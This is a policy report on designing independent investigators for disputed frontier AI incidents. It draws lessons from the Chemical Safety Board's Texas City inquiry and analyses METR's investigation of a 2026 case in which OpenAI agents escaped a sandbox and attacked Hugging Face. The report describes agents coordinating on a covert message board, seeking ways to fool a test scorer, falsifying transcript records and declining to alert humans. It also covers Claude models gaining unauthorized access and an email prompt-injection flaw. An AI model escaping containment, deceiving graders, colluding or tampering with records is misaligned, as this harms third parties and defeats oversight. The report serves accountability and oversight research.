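# Designing independent investigators for disputed frontier AI incidents

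## What is a safety investigator, and when is an AI incident disputed?

A safety investigator is a body that establishes why an accident happened and recommends changes, without setting rules or punishing anyone. The American practice began with aircraft. According to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, Congress told the Department of Commerce to investigate the causes of air accidents in 1926, and later moved the work between agencies before giving it to a dedicated body.

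Two such bodies serve as models here. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigates accidental chemical releases that kill or seriously injure people or do substantial damage to property. It issues no fines. By its own count, it has deployed investigators roughly 180 times and made more than 1,000 safety recommendations since 1998. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has done similar work for aircraft, trains, ships, highways and pipelines since 1967. The president nominates and the Senate confirms the five members who lead it. The NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations.

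AI has no equivalent safety investigator. In September 2026, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, wrote in The Guardian (quoted at length in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*) after OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They said that no government agency had "both the mandate and expertise" to investigate, and that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. In November, members of both parties in Congress backed a bill to create a cyber and AI review board, as DiMolfetta reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (2026). A body that filled this gap, which this report calls the proposed investigator, would have to work alongside several others that also examine accidents, and people often confuse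 their jobs.

### Four jobs

| Job | Purpose | Usual powers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety investigator | Find the causes that someone could change | Demand documents, testimony and access; no power to punish | Public report with recommendations |
| Regulator | Set rules and make companies follow them | Inspect, order corrections, withdraw products, fine | Rules, orders, penalties |
| Prosecutor or litigant | Fix blame and obtain punishment or damages | Compel evidence through a court | Verdict, judgment or settlement |
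| Auditor | Check a company's practices, usually before anything has gone wrong | Whatever access a contract or statute grants | Opinion or certificate |

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators can require a company to withdraw a model or correct a violation, and they can fine it, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). But a provider must investigate its own incident, and the law does not specifically require AI system providers to report what they find. The Act also has a panel of independent scientists who can raise an alert about a dangerous model, but they need a decision by the European Commission to compel access to it, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026).

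Prosecutors and litigants ask whether a defendant broke a particular law or owes a plaintiff money, which is a narrower question than an investigator's. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, and several state attorneys general expressed interest. A court case might bring out only the facts that bear on liability, and it can end in a settlement that explains nothing. In the U.S. Senate's *Clean Air Act Amendments Legislative History*, the committee that designed the CSB left blame and liability to the courts and told the board to pursue every circumstance that contributed to an accident, since several causes at once are "the norm". The board could also report that a factor "in all likelihood" played a part. The committee wanted the findings kept out of damages suits for two reasons. It expected the board's standard of evidence to be looser than a court's, and it thought companies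 would hand over less if they expected their statements to be used against them in a lawsuit.

Auditing is the job that AI companies and legislators have discussed most. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the word to mean third-party assessment of the companies' safety and security practices. Days after OpenAI disclosed the escape, six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models, with the Department of Commerce accrediting the auditors, according to Rep. Lieu's office. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested going further by embedding evaluators in the laboratories, with employee-level access and a right to publish. Auditors and embedded evaluators would be excellent witnesses after an accident but an awkward choice as investigators, because an auditor who had approved a test environment would have a reason to defend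 that approval if something later escaped from it.

### Why investigation stands apart from regulation

Regulators have the same problem on a larger scale. The U.S. Senate committee thought it unlikely that an agency that both writes rules and investigates accidents "would be quick to acknowledge" that its rules had fallen short. A plant that complies with every regulation can still explode, but the committee also complained that such agencies' investigations tend to find that somebody violated an existing rule and to neglect causes for which nobody can be cited.

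Congress had reached the first conclusion about transportation some years earlier. It had created the NTSB inside the Department of Transportation, then removed it in 1974. The department runs and regulates much of the transportation system, so investigators may have to criticize it to give an honest account of a crash. Under this separation, according to the CSB's *Agency Roles and Responsibilities*, the board examines both the regulator and the regulated company, and addresses recommendations to both. The separation is less clear-cut in practice, because the NTSB also decides appeals against enforcement actions by the aviation regulator and the Coast Guard, which is closer to a court's work than an investigator's.

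In the United States, the worry that a regulator will protect its own rules applies only weakly to AI for now, because there are few rules to protect. The complaint about inquiries that look only for broken rules applies fully. California had a law on frontier AI in July 2026, but it did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. An official who asked only whether OpenAI had broken that reporting rule could have closed the case quickly. The worry about self-protection will grow as governments test models themselves, because their test environments can fail too.

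### What an AI incident is made of

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A model is a computer system whose behavior comes mostly from its weights, a huge set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so developers guard them closely.

An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. For example, an agent can install a program, read the error message if the installation fails, and try again, whereas a chatbot might only explain how to install it. Ordinary software passes instructions to the model and carries out its actions, and faults in that software can also cause accidents. Developers test agents in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment that is supposed to stop them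 from affecting other systems. A containment failure occurs when an AI system acts outside the environment or permissions its developer meant to confine it to.

Such an event leaves records, including logs and transcripts. Logs are entries that computer systems make automatically about what ran, what went over the network, what changed, and when. A transcript covers one agent's run from start to finish: its instructions, its reasoning, its actions and the results that came back. The reasoning is called the chain of thought, and it is text that the model writes before it acts or answers. Investigators of human accidents have no close equivalent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) finds the chain of thought useful for identifying causes but warns that it does not always match whatever actually produced the action.

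### Five kinds of dispute

An incident is disputed when the developer and someone else disagree about it. They can disagree about five things, and evidence that settles one may not help settle another.

The parties may disagree about whether the event happened. Suppose an employee reports that an agent reached the open internet from its sandbox, and the company denies it. The denial could be sincere but wrong. According to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026), OpenAI's staff did not notice for weeks that a group of models had set up an internal message board and were exchanging ideas for cheating on tests. To prove that an event happened, an investigator needs one trustworthy trace of it, preferably from a machine that the developer does not run. Proving that it did not happen is much harder, because the investigator needs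 complete logs and some reason to believe they are complete.

Even when the parties agree that an incident happened, they may dispute which system caused it. Hugging Face announced that it had detected an intrusion and suspected an AI agent. The following week, OpenAI named two of its models as responsible, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, while KQED cited a Bloomberg count of three. An investigator has to match the victim's records of what arrived and when with the developer's records of which version of which model was running at that moment, and on what task. Neither set of records is enough to identify the system alone, and matching them depends on details such as timestamps and version numbers.

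Disputes about an incident's extent depend on what the evidence leaves out. In the Hugging Face case, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covered dates that OpenAI had chosen. Its agreed scope excluded whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone else. A developer can be truthful about every record it supplies and still leave a false impression of how far an incident spread, so an investigator needs to test whether the records are complete. METR did this for the dates it covered by drawing 100 of the agents' messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that had written each one. This kind of check reveals gaps in the transcripts but cannot reveal a second message board that nobody has mentioned.

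The cause is usually the hardest thing to agree on. Say a developer gives an agent a test with no honest solution, and the agent breaks out of its sandbox looking for a dishonest one. The developer may blame the broken test and a critic may blame the training, while a security engineer points to a permission that someone forgot to remove. All of them can be right. Ezell and colleagues sort causes into three groups and match each with the evidence that would test it:

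- System factors, such as training methods or faulty surrounding software, call for technical documentation and a history of what the developer changed between versions.
- Contextual factors, such as an unclear task or excessive access to tools, call for the user's instructions and details of the tools.
- Cognitive errors, by which they mean visible failures to notice, understand, decide or carry out (with no claim about a human-like mind), call for the transcript and above all its reasoning.

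Even with all of this, the answer may not be obvious. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made one of its models flatter users excessively. The company tentatively explained, in an account that Ezell and colleagues cite, that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. Identifying how such changes interacted can require rerunning the same version of the model under the same conditions, so an investigator may need access to the model as well as the paperwork.

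Finally, the two sides may disagree about whether the developer has fixed the problem. Microsoft's 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, had a flaw called EchoLeak, through which an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft addressed it. The public notices described what had happened but, as Ezell and colleagues point out, omitted the information needed to understand how and why the system had complied, so outsiders could not tell whether the patch had removed the weakness or only blocked one email. To judge a remedy, outsiders need the details of the patch and the defenses it changed, along with the original logs and reasoning. They also need to know what caused the incident, and if the developer does not disclose the cause, they have to trust its claim that the problem is fixed.

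### Evidence in the developer's hands

After a chemical fire, much of the evidence is physical and remains at the site. CSB investigators interview witnesses, gather company documents and send equipment and chemical samples to independent laboratories. Union representatives, emergency crews and officials from other agencies have often seen the site as well. After an AI incident, outsiders can examine little directly because the developer controls the transcripts, the training history, the weights and the details of the repair.

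Sometimes parties other than the developer hold evidence. Hugging Face had records of the intrusion into its systems. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes a British safety evaluation in which agents powered by the two companies' models took unauthorized actions online, so the evaluators held evidence too. But a victim sees only what reached its own systems, and a containment failure that stays inside the company may have no outside witness.

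Evidence can disappear without anyone hiding it, because companies routinely delete data for good reasons of privacy and cost. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers choose to have nothing stored unless the law required it. If a dispute arose in the sixth week after an incident, the relevant records could already have been deleted.

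The other difficulty, which has no real parallel in a refinery fire, is that an AI agent can falsify the record of what it did. METR found that in about 7% of some 1,300 transcripts, agents had made the record show one command when the computer had carried out another. The cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot. It is mildly reassuring that the reasoning beside such efforts was about fooling an automated scoring program, with no sign of an attempt to mislead human investigators. But METR also acknowledged that more ambitious tampering might not show in a transcript at all, so an investigator cannot verify a transcript by reading it more carefully and has to check it against records the agent had no means of reaching.

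## What could outside investigators establish about the 2026 attack on Hugging Face?

On August 26, 2026, OpenAI published a 37-page account of the attack, and three outside researchers it had invited in published a 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two of the researchers worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They established in great detail what OpenAI's agents did during one week in July, but almost nothing about why OpenAI had kept its tests running after several warnings, because their agreement with the company did not cover that question.

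### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI begins its account on May 8, with an agent in training that had to fill in a spreadsheet from files on the internet. The task was unintentionally impossible because the agent had no internet access. After a long search for another way, the agent tried to break out through one of its few tools, an internal library of software packages. It failed but left a stray file there. On May 12, another agent that lacked a file it needed deliberately left a note in the library: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found notes like this and began adding their own. They could use the library as a message board without hacking anything because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

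By May 26, agents were using information from the board to reach the open internet. Around then, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access. On June 26, agents took administrator control of the library. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and the staff who responded traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. They worked out that agents were using the library as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

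On July 4 the agents' heavy use of the library knocked it offline, and this time the responders found the takeover. OpenAI shut the library down, saved its storage and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. It resumed cybersecurity testing on July 7 with a fresh copy of the library, and by the next day the agents had a new message board.

OpenAI reports that in early July the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the board or understand the significance of agents communicating. Yet its responders had identified the board on June 27, and another team had seen it in use in May. Evidently, this information was not passed all the way up to those leaders. A safety investigator would want to find out where it stopped, and would ask the people on call what they had seen, whom they had told and what consequences they would have faced for stopping the test. OpenAI has conceded that,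 with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Its agreement with METR did not cover this subject.

### The attack and its source

On July 10 an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the public internet, and posted them on the board. Over the next three days agents used credentials together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. By OpenAI's count, they ran code in 41 parts of the company's live data-processing system and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they also got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and into a user's account at another service that OpenAI did not name. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13.

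Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19. The next day, after contacting Hugging Face about credentials found in its investigation, OpenAI concluded that its agents were the likely intruders, and it told the public on July 21. The attack had ended a week before OpenAI reached that conclusion, and during that week agents had broken into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

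OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the incident mainly as a security problem. It later saw the incident as misalignment, meaning that the models had resorted to methods nobody wanted in order to complete hard tasks. The initial view affected the evidence outside investigators received, because OpenAI chose the first transcripts it gave them as a security team would, by searching for steps in the intrusion. That is a poor way to find out what the agents were doing before they thought of attacking anyone.

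### The terms of the inquiry

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29 and started work on its premises that evening. They planned to stay two days but spent six, over three visits. METR took no fee, but OpenAI supplied free computing credits, and the team used about $400,000 worth. The team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

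The agreement set seven questions. Six concerned the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behavior. That question was fair and proved productive. But the agreement included no matching question about the training, so an inquiry under its terms could find fault with the test but not with the training.

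OpenAI said it chose the dates June 26 to July 13 because a model first gained administrator access to the package library on June 26 and the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. The transcripts supported the end date. The team's terms did not include checking the start date, and nearly every transcript the team read came from July 7 or later.

### What the agents did, and why

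About 1,200 agents used the main message board during that week and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, including more than 90% of those that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had named two models, while Bloomberg had counted three. METR's evidence fits OpenAI's account better, though METR could not rule out a small contribution from other models.

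The agents apparently attacked Hugging Face to learn how to cheat on ExploitGym without being caught. In ExploitGym, an agent proves that it has broken into a program by retrieving a secret string of data. An estimated 30 to 40% of the programs are impossible to break into in the way the task demands. Agents given those programs looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the strings without breaking into anything. They didn't submit the strings because they had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its string improperly. They then searched Hugging Face for information about how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the strings they already had.

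Jasper Jackson and Celia Ford, who write for Transformer, a publication about AI, described the attack as an attempt to get the answers. METR thinks understanding the scorer mattered more to the agents, many of which were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. The difference matters because a developer can prevent the theft of answers by guarding them, but that would do little to stop agents that want to deceive whoever is grading them.

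The agents' reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as out of bounds. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The team searched all the transcripts and found that between three and six agents had considered alerting a human, but none of them did. Investigators could not have learned any of this from Hugging Face's records alone.

### How fuller data changed the findings

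The investigators' understanding depended heavily on how much OpenAI had given them at the time.

| Visit | Material in hand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 transcripts, then some 200 more; the full message board arrived late on the last day | The team could draw no confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 or so transcripts and the full message board | The team sorted the messages, traced a sample to their authors and found that most of the relevant activity was missing |
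| August 15–16 | About 1,300 transcripts in all, after a simple search for agents that had used the main board | The team reconstructed the agents' main projects and discovered falsified records |

After its first visit, the team proposed that OpenAI supply broader data. OpenAI preferred to go ahead with what it had already supplied, because assembling the rest would take much longer. The team had said it would accept that if it could describe the gap in its report. On the second visit, the team measured the gap. In a random sample of 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could match only three to an author. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger scale and estimated that the dataset contained roughly 30% of the activity. OpenAI then invited the team back and produced some 1,200 transcripts, many of them new. When the team ran the test again, it found the exact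 action behind 93 of 100 messages and a likely author for six of the other seven.

In earlier drafts, the team took PHASEONE, a word that kept turning up in the messages, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was in fact an agent's name, and it usually referred to the agent that had organized much of the work and handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The investigators found the falsified records only on their third visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed them. If they had published after the second visit, they would have misunderstood the chief organizer and left out the tampering, even though they were careful and well qualified.

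OpenAI deserves credit for extending the inquiry twice, but nobody could have forced it to. The team's main leverage was that it might publicly say the data were incomplete. That may have prompted OpenAI to provide the larger dataset, but it would have had little effect on a company that did not mind looking evasive.

### AI agents as analysts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so three people could not read them in six days. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, report that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation".

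The team caught its AI analysts making several mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst did not make the deception clear. When the team asked a second analyst to check, it said the first might have exaggerated the problem, since the other agents on the board had approved the submission. The team saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but acknowledged that they might have missed it.

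These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The number of messages on the board comes from fairly simple searches that anyone with the data could repeat. The finding that agents rarely tried to hide from humans deserves less confidence because it depends much more on Sol's interpretation of what the agents meant. The team ran twelve searches over the full set of transcripts, each for a different kind of behavior, but didn't have time to absorb much of the analysis from three of them, including the one on agents evading security checks. With more time, people could have read more of the evidence themselves, and a model from another developer could have checked Sol's work. Still, the team was probably right that it could not have done the job without AI.

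### What the agreement left out

The investigators could not run the research model that drove the attack. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. Locking up such a model is sensible, but it prevented the most direct test of cause, which is to rerun the model with one thing changed.

The agreement also excluded how the behavior had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. METR had included all three in its earlier outline of what such an inquiry could cover. The agreement left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs as well. European regulators may not fill the gap, because their rules may not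 cover the research model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*).

Even within the agreed dates, the team had to take some things on trust. It saw only one transcript from before July 6, and OpenAI assured the team that nothing critical was missing from the preceding days. OpenAI also told the team that switching to a new package library had erased the old messages. But OpenAI wrote in its own report that it had saved the old library's storage, so a copy of those messages may still exist. An investigator with the power to demand that storage would ask for it early.

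The messages that the team did receive may also have been altered or incomplete. OpenAI copied them from the package library on July 20. By July 19, agents had gained administrator control of the computers that ran the library, so they could probably delete or edit messages. METR found no successful deletions and thought serious tampering unlikely, but it had no transcripts from those last days and could not check.

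The two reports also differ on a small point of fact. METR reports that the agent that searched for credentials on July 10 found two that worked, while OpenAI reports that it found 14. They may have counted different things. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its contents, so nobody was responsible for reconciling the two accounts.

### Redaction and the need for an invitation

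OpenAI could remove any information from METR's report that was not already public. In return, METR could describe the scope and terms of the inquiry in general and tell readers whether OpenAI had cut anything important that the text did not acknowledge. METR reported that OpenAI had made no such cuts. This safeguard is useful because readers at least know where information is missing. The acknowledged cuts include some context on how OpenAI had trained and used the research model. The team's private report to the company contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and the team had to paraphrase some of the others. Readers cannot check a paraphrase against the original, and the exact words can matter a good deal in working out why an agent did something.

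OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the team made corrections and adjusted structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew that their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They admit in a footnote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and the negotiation of redactions. They stand by their substantive claims, and nothing in the report suggests that they dropped a finding because of these concerns. But an investigator that did not need an invitation would not face this pressure.

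Jackson and Ford object that the model's developer, which has its own "personal, institutional and financial incentives", chose both the investigators and what they saw. They don't object to the researchers themselves, whom they rank among the most respected in their field. The investigators defend the arrangement by saying that OpenAI was forthcoming and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and that bringing in outsiders is valuable while a company is still working out what happened. They call the exercise "an excellent precedent".

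The two sides disagree less than they appear to. After publication, Cotra wrote that people should not have to rely on companies to bring in investigators or share data voluntarily. In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, raised the incident before a Senate subcommittee and argued that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

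The best argument for voluntary access is speed. The team was inside OpenAI eight days after the company's disclosure and published about four weeks later, when no public body could have done the same. It also had cooperative researchers to explain the data, help that a hostile company might make hard to get even under a legal order. But the speed also depended on OpenAI's consent, and a company with more to hide could have refused.

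### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it was planning an independent review with METR.

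The terms Anthropic announced in September are considerably broader than OpenAI's. They give METR eight weeks, extendable by mutual agreement, and access to transcripts from outside the incident period. Employees may share confidential information with the investigators. Anthropic also said it intended to give METR as much time as METR considered necessary.

Preparing for the inquiry uncovered a fourth incident before the agreement was public. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff found a set that the company's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed. The set contained the incident, which dated from January 2026. Anthropic then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

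Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Someone had misconfigured the test environment, leaving it connected to the internet, and the models' reasoning repeatedly described the systems they were attacking as simulated. By September Anthropic had concluded that the models discounted considerable evidence that the systems were real. It regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

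Anthropic obtained some of the new evidence by rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts after editing the information they saw. When Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, Claude Mythos 5 behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. METR had no opportunity to run similar tests on OpenAI's research model. If a developer can revise its account this much in six weeks, an investigator should treat the first explanation after an incident as provisional, even when the company offers it in good faith.

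METR does not appear to have published any findings from the Anthropic inquiry by early December 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, gives some idea of the difficulties it could meet when it does. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from other developers. METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also told them that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so readers who doubt METR's interpretation cannot test it against the others.

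## How does the US Chemical Safety Board investigate?

Unlike METR, which needed OpenAI's invitation to investigate, the CSB can investigate without a company's consent. If a chemical release kills someone at a plant, CSB investigators can enter the property, inspect the equipment and demand records.

### The mandate

Congress created the board in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. The statute, reprinted in the Chemical Safety Board's *Legislative Authority*, requires the board to investigate "or cause to be investigated" any accidental release that does serious harm to people or property, and to report the cause or probable cause to the public in writing. That wording leaves some room for other agencies to do the work, but the board may never forgo an investigation if a release kills or seriously injures a member of the public, or if it could have killed or injured a number of them or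 done substantial property damage. The duty therefore extends to some near misses. The NTSB leads on releases during transportation.

The CSB has no power to punish or to write safety rules. It can make binding rules only about accident reporting, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces them. The board can propose safety rules to the EPA and to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety. The U.S. Senate committee that designed the board hoped these proposals would push the EPA to use its new power to prevent chemical accidents, because it doubted the agency would do so otherwise. To protect the board from pressure in return, Congress barred other agencies and the courts from reviewing its reports.

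For seven years the board existed only in law because it had no money. President Clinton signed its first funding into law in the fall of 1997, according to *National Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Created* (1997) by the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, and the board began work in January 1998. The group said the country was having 21 chemical accidents a day at the time.

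### From the first report to the final vote

An investigation starts when the board learns of an accident. A Chemical Safety Board (2020) rule requires the plant's owner or operator to report any serious release. The board then decides whether to send a team. According to its *CSB Fact Sheet*, the board selects several major accidents a year for a thorough investigation.

The investigator in charge runs the case and appoints a colleague to label, file and track the evidence. This procedure comes from the board's internal protocol, as summarized in *U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Needs to Complete More Timely* (2013) by the EPA Office of Inspector General, which also audits the CSB. At the plant, investigators present their credentials and a written notice, and can then inspect files and equipment and take samples. They can also subpoena documents and witnesses. Employees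 and their representatives have a right to take part in the inspection.

Because the team shares the site with others, the law requires the CSB to coordinate with other safety agencies and to agree with OSHA on how to avoid duplicating work. Aviation investigators could keep insurers and potential claimants away from crash sites, but the Senate committee did not give the CSB that power. The committee told the board to preserve evidence for later lawsuits and to avoid tests that would jeopardize those lawsuits. This can constrain an investigation, since a laboratory may have to cut open a valve to examine it.

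The board then conducts interviews, document reviews and laboratory tests. If local interest is high enough, it holds a public meeting before the investigation ends to present preliminary findings and hear from residents and workers.

To work out the causes, a team can build a timeline and a logic tree. The tree starts with the accident, and the investigators work backward by asking what made each event possible. Suppose a tower overflowed because somebody had closed the outlet valve while liquid was still flowing in. The investigators then ask why the person closed it and why nobody noticed, and continue until they reach conditions that a company or regulator could have changed.

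The staff draft a report, and the board members discuss it, amend it and vote on it. The published version does not name individuals. Its recommendations go to whoever could prevent a similar accident, such as the company, a trade association, a union or a regulator.

The vote can be a weak point when the board has few members. A quorum is normally three of the five members, or all members in office if there are fewer than three. The board had only two members in May 2026, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The CSB's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (2026). Either could therefore block a report, because a tie results in no action. If only one member remained, that member could approve the budget but not a report or a safety recommendation.

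### The explosion at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. An emergency order kept 43,000 people indoors, and financial losses exceeded $1.5 billion. The Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) traces the accident to the restart of a unit after a month of maintenance. The unit made high-octane ingredients for gasoline.

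Workers were filling a 170-foot distillation tower, which separates lighter liquids from heavier ones. They pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours without letting any out, contrary to the startup instructions. The tower's gauge measured only the bottom nine feet. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid had reached 158 feet, but the control room's reading was 7.9 feet and falling. A backup alarm failed to sound.

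The liquid overflowed into a pipe that ran down the outside of the tower. The pressure at the bottom of the pipe roughly tripled and opened three relief valves, which discharged the liquid into a drum with an open stack. This design dated from the 1950s. In a safer system, a larger drum would have held the liquid and a flare would have burned off the vapor. Instead, the liquid filled the drum and shot out of the top of the stack. It evaporated as it fell, and at about 1:20 p.m. the vapor ignited, most likely because a pickup truck was idling nearby. The 15 people who died were contractors working in and around office trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

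### Why the workers overfilled the tower

BP finished its own investigation in December 2005. It maintained that personnel failures had played a major role because staff had not followed established procedures, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005). Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (2006) noted that BP's final report also identified underlying problems with its systems. The CSB agreed that workers had not followed the procedure, but it spent much of its investigation on why they hadn't and who had made that likely.

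It took its approach from the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. That board had complained that investigators often stop once they have found the part that broke and the person most closely connected with it. The organization then repairs the part, retrains or replaces the person, and wrongly believes it has solved the problem.

At Texas City, the CSB examined computer records from five years of earlier startups of the tower. In more than three-quarters of them, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range, and in nearly half it had stayed there for more than an hour. Workers had not reported this, and managers had not reviewed the records. The apparent gross error on the day of the explosion was a more extreme version of how the refinery usually started the tower.

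The workers were also badly equipped to notice the danger. They were probably tired, because they had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. The screen that showed how much liquid was leaving the unit did not show how much was going in. BP had started the unit despite earlier reports that the gauge was malfunctioning, and it had not assigned the extra control room operator that its staffing assessment recommended. It had cut its central training department from 28 people to eight, and the operators had no simulator for practicing a dangerous startup.

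There had been eight earlier serious releases from the same stack. The CSB wrote in its summary that nobody had investigated them, although it counted two safety investigations in a later chapter. OSHA had cited a similar drum and stack as unsafe in 1992, but withdrew the citation after Amoco, then the refinery's owner, argued that the design met industry standards. In 2002, BP's engineers proposed connecting the stack to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option.

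BP set out to cut the budget by 25% in 1999 and by another 25% for 2005, even though much of the refinery was in disrepair. The refinery's manager objected to the second cut and won back less than half of it.

BP's executives nevertheless believed that safety was improving, because they judged it mainly by the personal injury rate. The rate at Texas City was a third of the industry average, even though three people had died in accidents there in 2004. Injury rates mostly reflect common accidents such as falls, and a company can become very good at preventing falls while its towers and alarms deteriorate. The refinery's safety plan of March 15, 2005, included a warning that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months." On March 17, six days before the explosion, the manager told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever."

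### What the CSB found out about the regulator

After the explosion, OSHA found 301 willful violations at the refinery and fined BP $21 million, the largest fine it had issued until then. The CSB wanted to know what OSHA had been doing before the explosion.

OSHA had conducted one planned inspection of the refinery's process safety, in 1998. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases, as opposed to everyday injuries. According to OSHA's records, ten people died at the site over 20 years, and the agency collected $77,860 in penalties in that period, excluding an unsettled 2004 case. From 1995 until the explosion, federal inspectors carried out no planned, comprehensive process safety inspections at any US refinery. An OSHA official told the CSB that the agency's only fully trained and experienced team consisted of three or four inspectors in Houston. By comparison,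 Contra Costa County in California had five engineers to inspect 48 sites.

OSHA's rules also had a gap, because they required companies to assess how changes to equipment and procedures would affect safety, but not how mergers, staff reductions or budget cuts would. An inquiry limited to violations could have missed some of the most important causes of the explosion.

Even the CSB could not get everything it wanted from OSHA, another government agency. It repeatedly asked for documents and interviews about the number and training of these inspectors, but had not received them by the time it published.

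### Too few investigations, and slow ones

CSB investigators reached Texas City the morning after the explosion. They interviewed 370 people, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and published their final report almost two years later. In a statement released with the report, the board's chairman called the investigation the largest and most complex in the agency's history. The Senate committee had expected most reports within six months.

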